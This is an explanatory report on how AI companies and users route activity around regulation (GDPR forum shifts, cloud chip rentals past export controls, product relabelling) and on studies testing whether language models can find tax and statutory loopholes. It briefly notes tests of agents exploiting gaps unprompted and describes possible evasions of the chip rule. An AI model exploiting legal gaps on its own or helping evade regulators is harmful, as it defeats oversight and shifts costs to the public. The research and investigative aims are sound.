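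The DPC's best answer to its critics may be what it has obtained without fines. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives two examples. In June 2024 the DPC got Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. No lead authority had used such powers against an AI company before. An investigator who only counts fines will therefore underestimate what a regulator does. However, neither case produced a formal decision to show other companies where the limits are.

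### OpenAI moves under Irish supervision

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had no establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority there, and every national authority could act for its own residents. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary four days later. On 30 March the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT.

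OpenAI responded to the ban within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, letting people opt out of having their data used for training and adding an age check. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, on conditions that included an information campaign in the Italian media, but continued to investigate. It opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024.

Twenty days later, on 15 February, the DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and so became the lead authority. Other national authorities sent their OpenAI files to Dublin. The Garante passed on the infringements it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished, such as OpenAI's failure to notify it of the March 2023 breach. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It also found that OpenAI had no legal basis for training the models and that its age checks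 were inadequate.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court of first instance, accepted the first and annulled the decision in full because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The judge relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which concluded that when a company from outside the EEA sets up its main or single establishment in an EEA country during a case, the case moves to that country's authority unless there has already been a final decision. The Garante replied that this applied only to continuing infringements, since the EDPB had written that the questions before it "mainly relate" to those. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine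 the infringement before it knew which authority was competent, and could split one case among several authorities.

The fine has been annulled, but in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The Garante has "temporarily removed" its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), from its website.

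Lawyers disagree about whether the DPC can pursue the allegations against OpenAI. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) says the case file "merely changes hands" and the DPC will presumably take it up. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, the judgment ended Italy's authority over the case without giving it to Ireland, so nobody can punish what OpenAI did before it had an Irish establishment.

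The Board's opinion gives some support to the first view, because it provides for the transfer of "every pending proceeding" and allows the new authority to use the evidence that the old one gathered. But a Board opinion cannot give the DPC a power it lacks under the GDPR. A later report by the Board's ChatGPT taskforce refers to transferring cases about continuing infringements, which is closer to the Garante's position. The data breach is the hardest matter to assign to a regulator. According to PPC Land, OpenAI had to report it within 72 hours, so the deadline passed on 23 March 2023, the day before the Irish company existed. This gap is only a possibility until the DPC decides a case about the launch period or the EU's Court of Justice rules on the point.

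It is also unclear whether OpenAI planned any of this. The Rome court made no finding on intent. Forming a company takes some preparation, so the four days between the breach and the incorporation are weak evidence of a plan. A business with millions of European users also has ordinary reasons to open an office there.

Whatever OpenAI intended, others can now copy the sequence. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. Under the Rome court's reasoning, every pending case would have to move if DeepSeek opened an office and had it recognised a month before the first fine. In 2019 the Board saw the danger of what it called "forum 'hopping'" and asked authorities to check that a new establishment is real and lasting. That check catches a letterbox company but not a real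 office opened at a convenient moment, because a company that opens one is doing what the rule asks. Such a move would be avoision if the company timed it to defeat a pending case.

### Clearview AI stays away

Clearview AI, an American company, took the opposite route. It collects images of faces from the public internet and lets customers search them by facial recognition. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents and issued an enforcement notice (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The UK has left the EU's one-stop shop but keeps a close copy of the GDPR.

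Clearview denied that the Commissioner had jurisdiction, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed. According to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, the tribunal accepted that UK law could reach a company abroad in a case like this. But DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) reports that Clearview sold its service only to law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and to their contractors. The tribunal held that this put Clearview's processing outside the subject matter of the law.

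The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025 and held that the Commissioner did have jurisdiction. According to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*, the lower tribunal still had to hear Clearview's substantive objections to the fine. In December 2025 Clearview also won permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal. UK law does not let the Commissioner recover a penalty while an appeal against it is pending, so three and a half years after the fine, the Commissioner still could not collect any of it.

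In the EU, a company without an establishment gets no lead authority and may face a separate case in every country. The Garante's ban on DeepSeek shows that such a case can shut a company out of a national market. Collecting a fine is harder. The Board's 2019 opinion says, in a passage on changes of lead authority, that the new authority can enforce its decision because the company has an establishment on its territory. If a company has no office, staff or bank account in the country, the authority that fines it must rely on the company to pay or on a foreign court to help.

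| | Office in one EEA country | No office in the EEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can investigate | Mainly the lead authority | Every national authority |
| What the company gains | One regulator, in a country it chose | Fines that are hard to collect |
| What it risks | A binding decision for the whole EEA | Parallel cases and national bans |

Most companies that offer services to people in the EU without an establishment there must still appoint a representative in the EU. The representative is a contact for the authorities, but appointing one does not make the one-stop shop apply. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly because it had appointed its representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. A company already using the one-stop shop also cannot end a case by leaving the EU. If its establishment there disappears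 before the final decision, each national authority regains full jurisdiction, according to the Board's opinion.

### New procedure from April 2027

EU lawmakers have done more to address the delays than the choice of regulator. *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026) reports that they adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 on 26 November 2025. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but it covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. Older cases, including any that OpenAI still faces over the launch of ChatGPT, will continue under the existing procedure.

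The regulation sets common criteria for admissibility, so a complaint accepted in Vienna should not fail in Dublin for lack of a detail that only Irish procedure requires. It also introduces deadlines and requires the authority that receives a cross-border complaint to send it promptly to the lead authority. The deadlines will make delay easier for an investigator to prove, because whether a case is late will be a matter of law and not just the complainant's opinion.

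Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* describes a new early resolution procedure, under which an authority can close a complaint if the alleged violation has already stopped, though the complainant can object. This will resolve many small complaints, such as those about a data request that the company answered late. But it might also let a company break the rules during a launch, stop once somebody complains and ask the authority to close the complaint.

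Germany, France, Spain and Italy had formally expressed concern about Ireland's enforcement record. Under the regulation, a company's main establishment still determines which regulator leads. PPC Land warned in 2025 that the proposal would create about ten types of procedure and could slow enforcement further. Nobody can test that prediction until the first cases under the new rules have finished.

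### Signs an examiner can check

**Where the company makes its decisions.** In February 2024 the Board narrowed the definition of a main establishment. National Law Review's *EDPB Versus Ireland?* (2024) summarises the Board's opinion: a European headquarters counts only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry those decisions out. If managers in California decide what data to train on and the Dublin office only handles correspondence, the company has no main establishment in the EU and cannot use the one-stop shop on that basis. The company must prove that its headquarters qualifies, and other authorities may challenge the claim. The law firm RPC's *EDPB adopts opinion on “main establishment” of a controller in the EU* points to privacy policies and records of processing as evidence. Those documents are easy to rewrite, so an examiner should also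 ask who approved the last few product launches, where those people work, and whether the European office has ever stopped or changed a launch.

A company with only one EU office may argue that the Board's stricter test does not apply to it, because the Board was interpreting the words "main establishment". The Rome court classed OpenAI's subsidiary as a "single establishment" instead, and relied on the DPC's recognition without examining where OpenAI took its decisions.

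**When the establishment appeared.** The examiner should put the company's incorporation, first local hires, request for recognition and recognition on the same timeline as the regulator's first contact, opening of formal proceedings and final decision. The conclusion can depend on which dates are compared. OpenAI incorporated its subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, which suggests that the ban did not prompt it, but the DPC recognised the subsidiary only after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. Job advertisements or a lease from before the first inquiry would suggest an ordinary expansion, while an email tying the opening date to a pending fine would suggest that the company was trying to avoid the regulator.

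To check **whether a complaint got lost between authorities**, the examiner notes when the first authority received it, when it passed the complaint on, when the lead authority accepted it and when a draft decision followed. The GDPR lets complainants go to court if the competent authority has not told them about progress or the outcome within three months, so a longer silence is a warning sign, though it may only mean a backlog. To find out, the examiner can ask both authorities in writing which of them is responsible for the conduct, and for which dates. If the first replies that it is no longer responsible for the case and the second that the conduct predates its powers, nobody is handling the complaint.

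## How AI companies and users route activity through gaps

A company that moves out of a regulator's reach has to consider how the regulator will respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold therefore model AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns, first within one country and then across many. They use "evade" to cover both lawful arbitrage and breaking the law.

### Comply, evade or leave

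The game inside one country has up to four moves:

1. The government decides whether to regulate a harm that AI causes.
2. If it does, companies comply or evade.
3. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. Companies can then withdraw from the market.

This can end in four ways. The government may never regulate, because the harm looks small, enforcement costs too much or the regulator serves the companies it oversees. Companies may adapt their products to comply. Some may comply while others evade, which leaves unlawful products on sale next to lawful ones. Or companies may leave, as Google and Meta left China over its censorship laws. Gaps persist when only some companies comply, and Lancieri and colleagues expect this outcome where a government lacks the technical capacity or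 political will to close the gaps, especially if it needs help from abroad.

A hypothetical company's choice between complying with a rule, restructuring around it and leaving the market depends on how the three options compare. Complying would cost €10 million a year. Restructuring would cost €2 million, but the company would lose another €20 million if the government extended its reach. If the company puts the chance of that at 50%, restructuring has an expected cost of €12 million, which is more than the cost of complying. The company therefore complies if the market earns it more than €10 million, and leaves otherwise.

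Now suppose the company can route the activity through a second country with lighter rules, where it would pay an extra €3 million a year in taxes and wages. The second country would lose that money if it tightened its rules or helped the first government's investigators, so it has a reason to do neither. If this cuts the chance of a successful extension to 20%, evading costs €9 million (€2 million for restructuring, €3 million in taxes and wages, and an expected loss of €4 million), and the company evades.

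Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR. The Irish record is more mixed than that, since it includes large fines and interventions against Meta and X. But their general point holds even without capture, because a government that wants jobs can be lenient without anyone corrupting it.

When many countries regulate, governments may keep their own regimes and tolerate some arbitrage, or they may harmonise their rules. One large market may also set the standard for everyone because companies find one strict version cheaper than several, as when Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Finally, countries may insist on separate regimes whatever the consequences. Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to this last outcome for AI, with governments asserting control over computing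 infrastructure and training data and cooperating only where they benefit.

### Training a model abroad

Copyright law is national, so British copyright law applies only to copying done in Britain. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had copied Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped this claim mainly because it could not prove that the training took place in the UK. The training had run on Amazon cloud servers in another country.

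Getty's second argument did not depend on where the model was trained. UK law also forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a protected work, and Getty argued that the trained model was one. DLA Piper (2025) points out that if this argument had succeeded, Getty could have kept the model out of the UK even if all the copying had happened elsewhere. The High Court rejected it because it found that the model's weights had never stored copies of the photographs (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

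According to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, if a developer trains a model outside the UK, British photographers and artists cannot sue in the UK over either the copying of their work or the import of the model. Neither point is settled. The High Court of England and Wales did not decide the copying claims in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), and it required the order to record that Getty had fought them to closing submissions "and then abandoned" them, so that nobody could later suggest otherwise. The judge ruled against Getty on the import but gave it permission to appeal, because the question was new and important and "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the appeal hearing in 2026. Unless the Court of Appeal disagrees with the judge, importing a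 model trained abroad does not itself infringe UK copyright.

Training abroad did not put Stability entirely beyond the law's reach. Getty says the training took place in the United States, and it has refiled its American case in California, according to Mills & Reeve. That case will probably turn on fair use, a broad exception in US copyright law. According to TechnoLlama, American courts are leaning towards accepting fair use for AI training, except where developers used pirated libraries, but the question is far from settled. The place of training thus decided which country's exceptions applied. EU lawmakers have tried to prevent this by stating in the AI Act's preamble that providers of general-purpose models on the EU market should respect EU copyright law wherever they train.

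Nothing in the case shows that Stability chose the servers to avoid British copyright, and cloud customers have many ordinary reasons to use a foreign data centre. Getty noticed the problem because the model produced images with Getty's watermark on them. (It won limited findings of trade mark infringement over the watermarks, and the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against them.) But a watermark doesn't show where the servers were. Getty's side wrote in June 2025 that its decision to abandon the training claims reflected "the impact of oral evidence", so the location was still disputed at trial, though the case had begun in 2023. Investigators in similar cases should ask for the cloud contracts and server regions at the start.

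### Renting chips abroad

With chips, the reason the work moved is much clearer. The United States requires a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China. But Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the underlying statute covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, and a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Malaysia receives no item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, took this view of cloud services in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies built their compliance systems on this view for nearly twenty years.

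As a result, the rules treated buying chips differently from renting them. Since November 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence to buy the chips, even if the company itself is in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But a Malaysian-owned data centre could import the same chips and rent them to that company.

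Chinese companies used the opening on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Alibaba and ByteDance training language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had also sought restricted technology through clouds in third countries. Carnegie stresses that such rentals were neither secret nor illegal at the time.

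How much this added to China's computing power is uncertain. IAPS cites reports of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents (one equals the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) and calculates that they would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%, which implies an existing stock of about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 and calls this a third of China's total. That implies a total near 2 million, to which the rented chips would add only about a third. By these estimates, the lawful route was roughly as large as the illegal one, although Epoch's range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

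Outsiders could see much of this because data centres are large buildings with known owners, and journalists and researchers reported the biggest contracts, but they could not see who was running which job on which machine. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government could not see this either, unless it made cloud companies check and report who their customers were. By August 2026 BIS was mapping Chinese rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) credits the Chinese model Kimi K3 with exposing the loophole. A capable product from a company that could not buy the hardware is a useful sign that it rented chips, though smuggled chips or better engineering could equally explain it.

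The government then extended its reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, changed the position as follows:

| Transaction | Before the rule | Since the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping advanced chips to China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Selling them to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | Licence needed | Licence needed |
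| Shipping them to a Japanese data centre that rents significant capacity to a Chinese company | Generally no licence | Licence needed |
| Shipping them to a Malaysian-owned data centre with no Chinese customers | Generally no licence | Licence needed |

The last row reflects a separate requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also addresses the ally problem in the game. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls, so a host that earned money from lenience now has to weigh that income against the possible restrictions.

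The rule puts a condition on the shipment of chips, so companies might look for new gaps in several places. Chips already installed abroad may be harder to regulate this way, which matters when customers have reserved them for years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the word "significant" in quotation marks. That word may be a weak point, because customers could try to spread their demand over several data centres to keep each share small. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts. A company could rent a cluster for recommendations and train a language model on it at night. Whether any of this works will depend on the due diligence that the rule requires of data centres, which must investigate both their customers and those customers' owners.

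Congress is considering a broader fix, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency explicit authority over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, eeNews Europe reported, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. The Senate version counts only renting raw machines as cloud access. IAPS objects that a Chinese company could then train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies data and settings. The House version appears to cover even finished software, which could let the agency restrict access to American AI models themselves.

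Some in the administration saw less need for new law. Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a Forbes report in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says "we have all the rules we need, we just need them enforced". The report also describes suspicions about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) likewise says Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Selling access was not generally unlawful in itself before November 2026, so an investigator of Megaspeed's earlier conduct would need to establish something more, such as a false statement to a supplier or the removal of chips from the data centre.

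### Changing the label

A service can also fall outside a regime without the expense of moving its servers, if the regime's categories do not describe it.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on services where users encounter one another's content, on search services and on services that publish pornography. In November 2024, after newspapers reported that Character.AI users had made chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers, Ofcom, which enforces the Act, published an open letter explaining how it applies to chatbots. The Act covers sites that let users build and share chatbots, as well as chatbots that search the web. A chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, without searching the web or producing pornography, fits none of the categories, even if it gives the same harmful answer as a chatbot that is covered.

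The difference mattered in January 2026, when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where users had posted the images. In February it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of how the Act applies to chatbots. It was, however, considering whether the service had proper age checks for pornography. Also that month, the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. An investigator needs to check whether that change was in force on the date of the conduct.

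Nothing suggests that xAI offered a separate app to escape the Act. Lawmakers designed the Act for social media and search engines, and the app did not fit either category. But other companies can learn from the case that they would have fewer duties if they removed both the sharing button and web search from a chatbot. Such a gap can also go unnoticed. Victims, journalists and Ofcom found out about the images on X because the images were public. If a user makes the same image in a private session and doesn't share it, only the user and the company can know.

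Health products show more clearly how a label can affect which rules apply. In the United States, software that a company intends for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. The FDA relies heavily on the seller's own claims to judge intent. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, because the company had launched, without clearance, a feature that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature. The FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance and accepted that some wearables that estimate blood pressure can count as wellness products if their makers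 intend them only for wellness use. The revision made WHOOP's argument considerably stronger than it had looked in July, although the sensor worked the same way.

AI therapy chatbots sit on the same boundary, and in this case a company changed its wording. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with exceptions for administrative and supporting work under a licensed professional. The following month, the Associated Press reported that Earkick, a mental health app, had stopped describing its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care". The company said it did not diagnose anyone. The change may have been an honest correction, since calling a chatbot a counselor could mislead people who need one. It would be avoision if the app still gave what amounts to therapy under the new name, and an investigator would have to examine its conversations rather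 than its website to find out.

Apps like these also tend to fall outside HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, and a company that sells an app directly to consumers is usually none of these. The Federal Trade Commission can still act if the company deceives its users or fails to report a breach of their health data. Labels are the easiest route to detect from outside, because the company has to publish them. An investigator can compare archived copies of the website and app store page with the product's release notes. If the description changed but the product didn't, the investigator should ask why.

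### Utah's prescribing pilots

Regulators sometimes create these gaps themselves. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax state rules for a company while it tests a product under conditions. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. The system can renew nearly 200 drugs, excluding controlled substances.

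A second pilot began on 5 October 2026 (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). It lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

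Utah can relax only its own law. States regulate the practice of medicine and the federal government regulates medical devices, and software that prescribes could be described as either. Congress has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device, but only if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Nolla can try to fit that description while a physician approves each prescription, but the argument becomes much harder once the physician sees only a weekly sample. Federal drug law also requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. The sponsor of the Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, evidently thought this wording left room for doubt, since the bill would let an AI qualify as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA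 had approved or cleared it.

None of this makes the pilots abusive. The companies asked the responsible state authority, which agreed publicly and set conditions. The programme exists to let companies do what the ordinary rules forbid and to learn from the results, so taking part doesn't defeat its purpose. In a coverage matrix, the state cell would be marked "exempt", with the agreement as its source, and the federal cell would list an open question for the FDA. Utah and the companies advertised the arrangement, but the AI's mistakes are less visible. The reviewing physicians and the state will see some of them, and how many they see after the 500th patient will depend on the size of the weekly sample.

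### Do developers move for lighter rules?

Companies that can move a training run or a product label might also move themselves. Nussbaum's *Offshore* (2023) forecast an "offshore" AI industry like the one in finance. In his example, a Bermuda holding company runs an algorithm licensed from Ireland on data from a country with weak privacy law, in a rented Brazilian data centre, and sends the profits to Guernsey. Shipowners already register vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter safety and labour rules, and he argues that software will be even harder to tie to one jurisdiction than ships, which are huge and which anyone can track. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warned in March 2026 that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer restrictions.

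Both are forecasts, and neither measures any relocation. Companies that sell to the public are probably less likely to relocate, because moving the head office to Bermuda would not free a company from its duties under the AI Act or the GDPR unless it also gave up its European customers, and few want to. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI kept the Irish subsidiary it had formed that March.

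Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple instead delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. In the game, this is a partial withdrawal. It differs from arbitrage, which would give Europeans the product under lighter rules, because they do not get it at all. Lancieri and colleagues also suggest that the Trump administration's deregulation may invite companies to shift operations to the United States. Such a shift would be hard to detect because most of the leading Western developers were already there, along with the investors and many of the engineers they depend on.

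The haven argument is stronger for people who don't need access to a market. Nussbaum's Bermuda company wants to influence an election in a neighbouring country but doesn't sell to the voters there, so a threat to bar it from the market means little. He expected models to become smaller and cheaper to run, so that organisations with less to lose than a large developer could use them. In such cases, where no single regulator sees all the countries involved, he relies heavily on whistleblowers and journalists, who have exposed many of the worst abuses in offshore finance.

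A haven also lets the harm fall on outsiders. Panama registers ships that sail mostly elsewhere, and an island that hosted an election-meddling company would likewise expose mostly foreigners to harm. By contrast, the patients affected by Utah's relaxed rules live in Utah, so the officials who relaxed them will hear from their own voters if the AI prescribes badly. An investigator can therefore tell an experiment from a haven by checking where the people who bear the risk live.

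The chip rentals are the best evidence so far that lighter rules can move AI work across borders. Tencent and ByteDance kept their headquarters in China but sent computing jobs abroad, because the American rule depended on where the chips were and jobs can be sent over a network. Someone who counted only new headquarters in lenient countries would have missed this shift.

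## Testing whether AI models can find gaps in rules

As far as anyone has shown, people devised the routes described so far. AI could make such routes easier to find, but only if a model can spot gaps when asked. Researchers have tested this ability on known tax strategies, statutes in which lawyers planted flaws, German regulations in force, and tax law translated into code. SocioHack and other tests address the separate question of whether an agent exploits gaps unprompted.

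### Known tax strategies

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) introduces Shelter Check, a dataset of 36 known strategies for cutting US taxes. Of these, 29 come from the US tax agency's public list of abusive transactions, and the rest come from court decisions, publicised flaws in a 2017 tax law and an agency news release. These sources leave out details that a taxpayer would need, so a tax lawyer reconstructed each strategy step by step. The dataset is small because each reconstruction took at least nine hours and many such lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour.

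Each entry contains the relevant legal texts, the background facts, the taxpayer's goals, the steps of the strategy and a numbered legal analysis of why the steps arguably achieve those goals. In one entry, a foreigner owns an asset with a tax cost of $100 that is now worth $20, and the goal is for an American taxpayer to claim the $80 loss. The 36 analyses have 193 steps in total. Every entry also has an adversarial step that replaces one of the real steps and makes the strategy fail. In the example, this step gives a crucial legal power to the foreigner instead of the taxpayer, so the taxpayer saves no tax.

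Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked the models to apply two standards. An analysis is "viable" if somebody could reasonably argue it. This corresponds to the "reasonable basis" standard, which can protect taxpayers from penalties if they disclose the strategy. An analysis is "correct" if it is legally right and so should survive in court. Many real strategies are viable but not correct, and their users hope that nobody audits them. Both standards matter to a company deciding whether to exploit a gap, because a viable strategy can lower the expected penalty even if a court would reject it.

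The table shows how many items each model accepted, first as viable and then as correct. For the last two columns, the models did not see the lawyer's analysis.

| Model | Analysis steps (of 193) | Original strategies (of 36) | Broken strategies (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 193 / 166 | 35 / 26 | 12 / 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 193 / 170 | 35 / 22 | 20 / 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 185 / 157 | 34 / 31 | 14 / 0 |
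| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | 192 / 178 | 36 / 26 | 31 / 11 |

Some of these numbers reflect how the researchers built the test. They revised the analyses until o3 and Claude accepted every step as viable, so the two perfect scores in the first column are weak evidence of those models' ability. Gemini still rejected eight steps, some of them because it did not know that a US company pays no tax on dividends from a US subsidiary it wholly owns. The researchers also rewrote the adversarial steps until o3, Claude and Gemini stopped judging any broken strategy correct. Before that, the models had often assumed facts that would make the strategy work. The three zeros therefore result from the rewriting and can't fairly be compared with Llama's 11, because the researchers did not use Llama when rewriting the steps.

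The most informative result is the share of broken strategies that each model accepted as viable, because nobody adjusted the test to improve that share. A tax expert would have accepted none, but the best model accepted a third and Claude accepted more than half.

After testing whether models could judge strategies, the researchers tested whether they could produce them. They removed one step from a strategy and asked for a replacement, and the best models earned full marks on slightly more than half of 144 steps. In a harder test, two models from 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the legal texts, facts and goals but none of the steps. An expert gave full marks to any strategy that would work, even if it differed from the original. o1-preview earned full marks on 11 of its 36 attempts, and Claude on 7 of its 36.

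One of o1-preview's 11 successes appears to be new. It would let a taxpayer claim most of a loss while other people take most of the matching gain. The researchers searched court decisions and tax agency documents and found no earlier description. They think the model's training data probably didn't include a private one, because tax advisers guard their plans closely.

This shows that a model could invent a tax strategy as early as 2024, but o1-preview had a lot of help. Its prompt contained the legal texts and facts behind a known strategy, so it did not have to work out which parts of US tax law to combine. An expert, not a court, judged that the new strategy would work. One new strategy in 72 attempts is also too little evidence to estimate how often a model would find another.

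### Why accepting broken strategies matters

A model that invents strategies produces mostly failures, so someone has to sort the working strategies from the broken ones. Suppose it proposes 100 strategies, of which 10 would work. At the rates in the table for the viable standard, o3 would keep nearly all 10 working strategies and 30 of the 90 broken ones, leaving about 40 for an expert to read. With Claude Sonnet 4, the expert would have to read about 60, and with Llama, nearly 90 of the 100.

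Llama accepted all 36 original strategies as viable, more than any other model, because it accepted almost every strategy. A test without broken strategies would have ranked it first. Testers therefore need to include broken strategies and report how many of them the model accepts.

The models did even worse at grading strategies that other models had written. Blair-Stanek and colleagues compared the models' grades with an expert's by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude. Claude gave no strategy the lowest grade and was more generous than the expert half the time.

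If a lawyer still has to check dozens of bad ideas, a company will save less by using AI than in the earlier example, which assumed that cheap legal reasoning would cut the cost of using a gap from €120,000 to €10,000. The company can skip the lawyer and let an agent file whatever looks viable, but then some of its filings will use strategies that do not work, and it may owe back taxes and penalties. The public also loses, because the tax stays unpaid until somebody audits the company.

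The same models could help a tax agency find strategies before taxpayers do, and the researchers want their work used that way. They gave all 36 strategies to researchers at the US tax agency but published only five. They withheld the others partly to keep them from people who want to avoid tax, and partly because training future models on them would spoil the test. The code is public and runs on the five published strategies, so an investigator can use it to test a current model. But five strategies are very few, and a newer model may have been trained on them.

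### Flaws that lawyers planted

Software engineers call a flaw a zero-day if its developer does not know about it and so has had no time to fix it. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, apply the idea to law. Their definition has five criteria:

1. The flaw is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact.
2. It takes effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
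3. It comes to light from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute does not count.
4. It seriously disrupts government or another part of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to fix.

Their main example is the Australian citizenship crisis of 2017. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but other countries' laws also determine who is a dual citizen. When people realised what this meant for sitting members, the deputy prime minister had to resign, the government's majority came under threat, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. Most of the gaps that companies exploit would not meet this definition, because a relabelled app or a well-placed subsidiary weakens oversight without bringing a government to a halt.

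Testing models on real flaws of this kind would be dangerous, so volunteer lawyers planted artificial ones. For each puzzle, a lawyer chose an area of law they knew well, found a technical clause on which much of the statute depended, and changed it slightly so that it still looked sensible but no longer worked as intended. In one puzzle, the lawyer narrowed some definitions. The new wording still matched the ordinary meaning of the words, but anyone who traced the definitions through the rest of the statute would find that the statute no longer prohibited conduct most people would expect to be illegal. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write.

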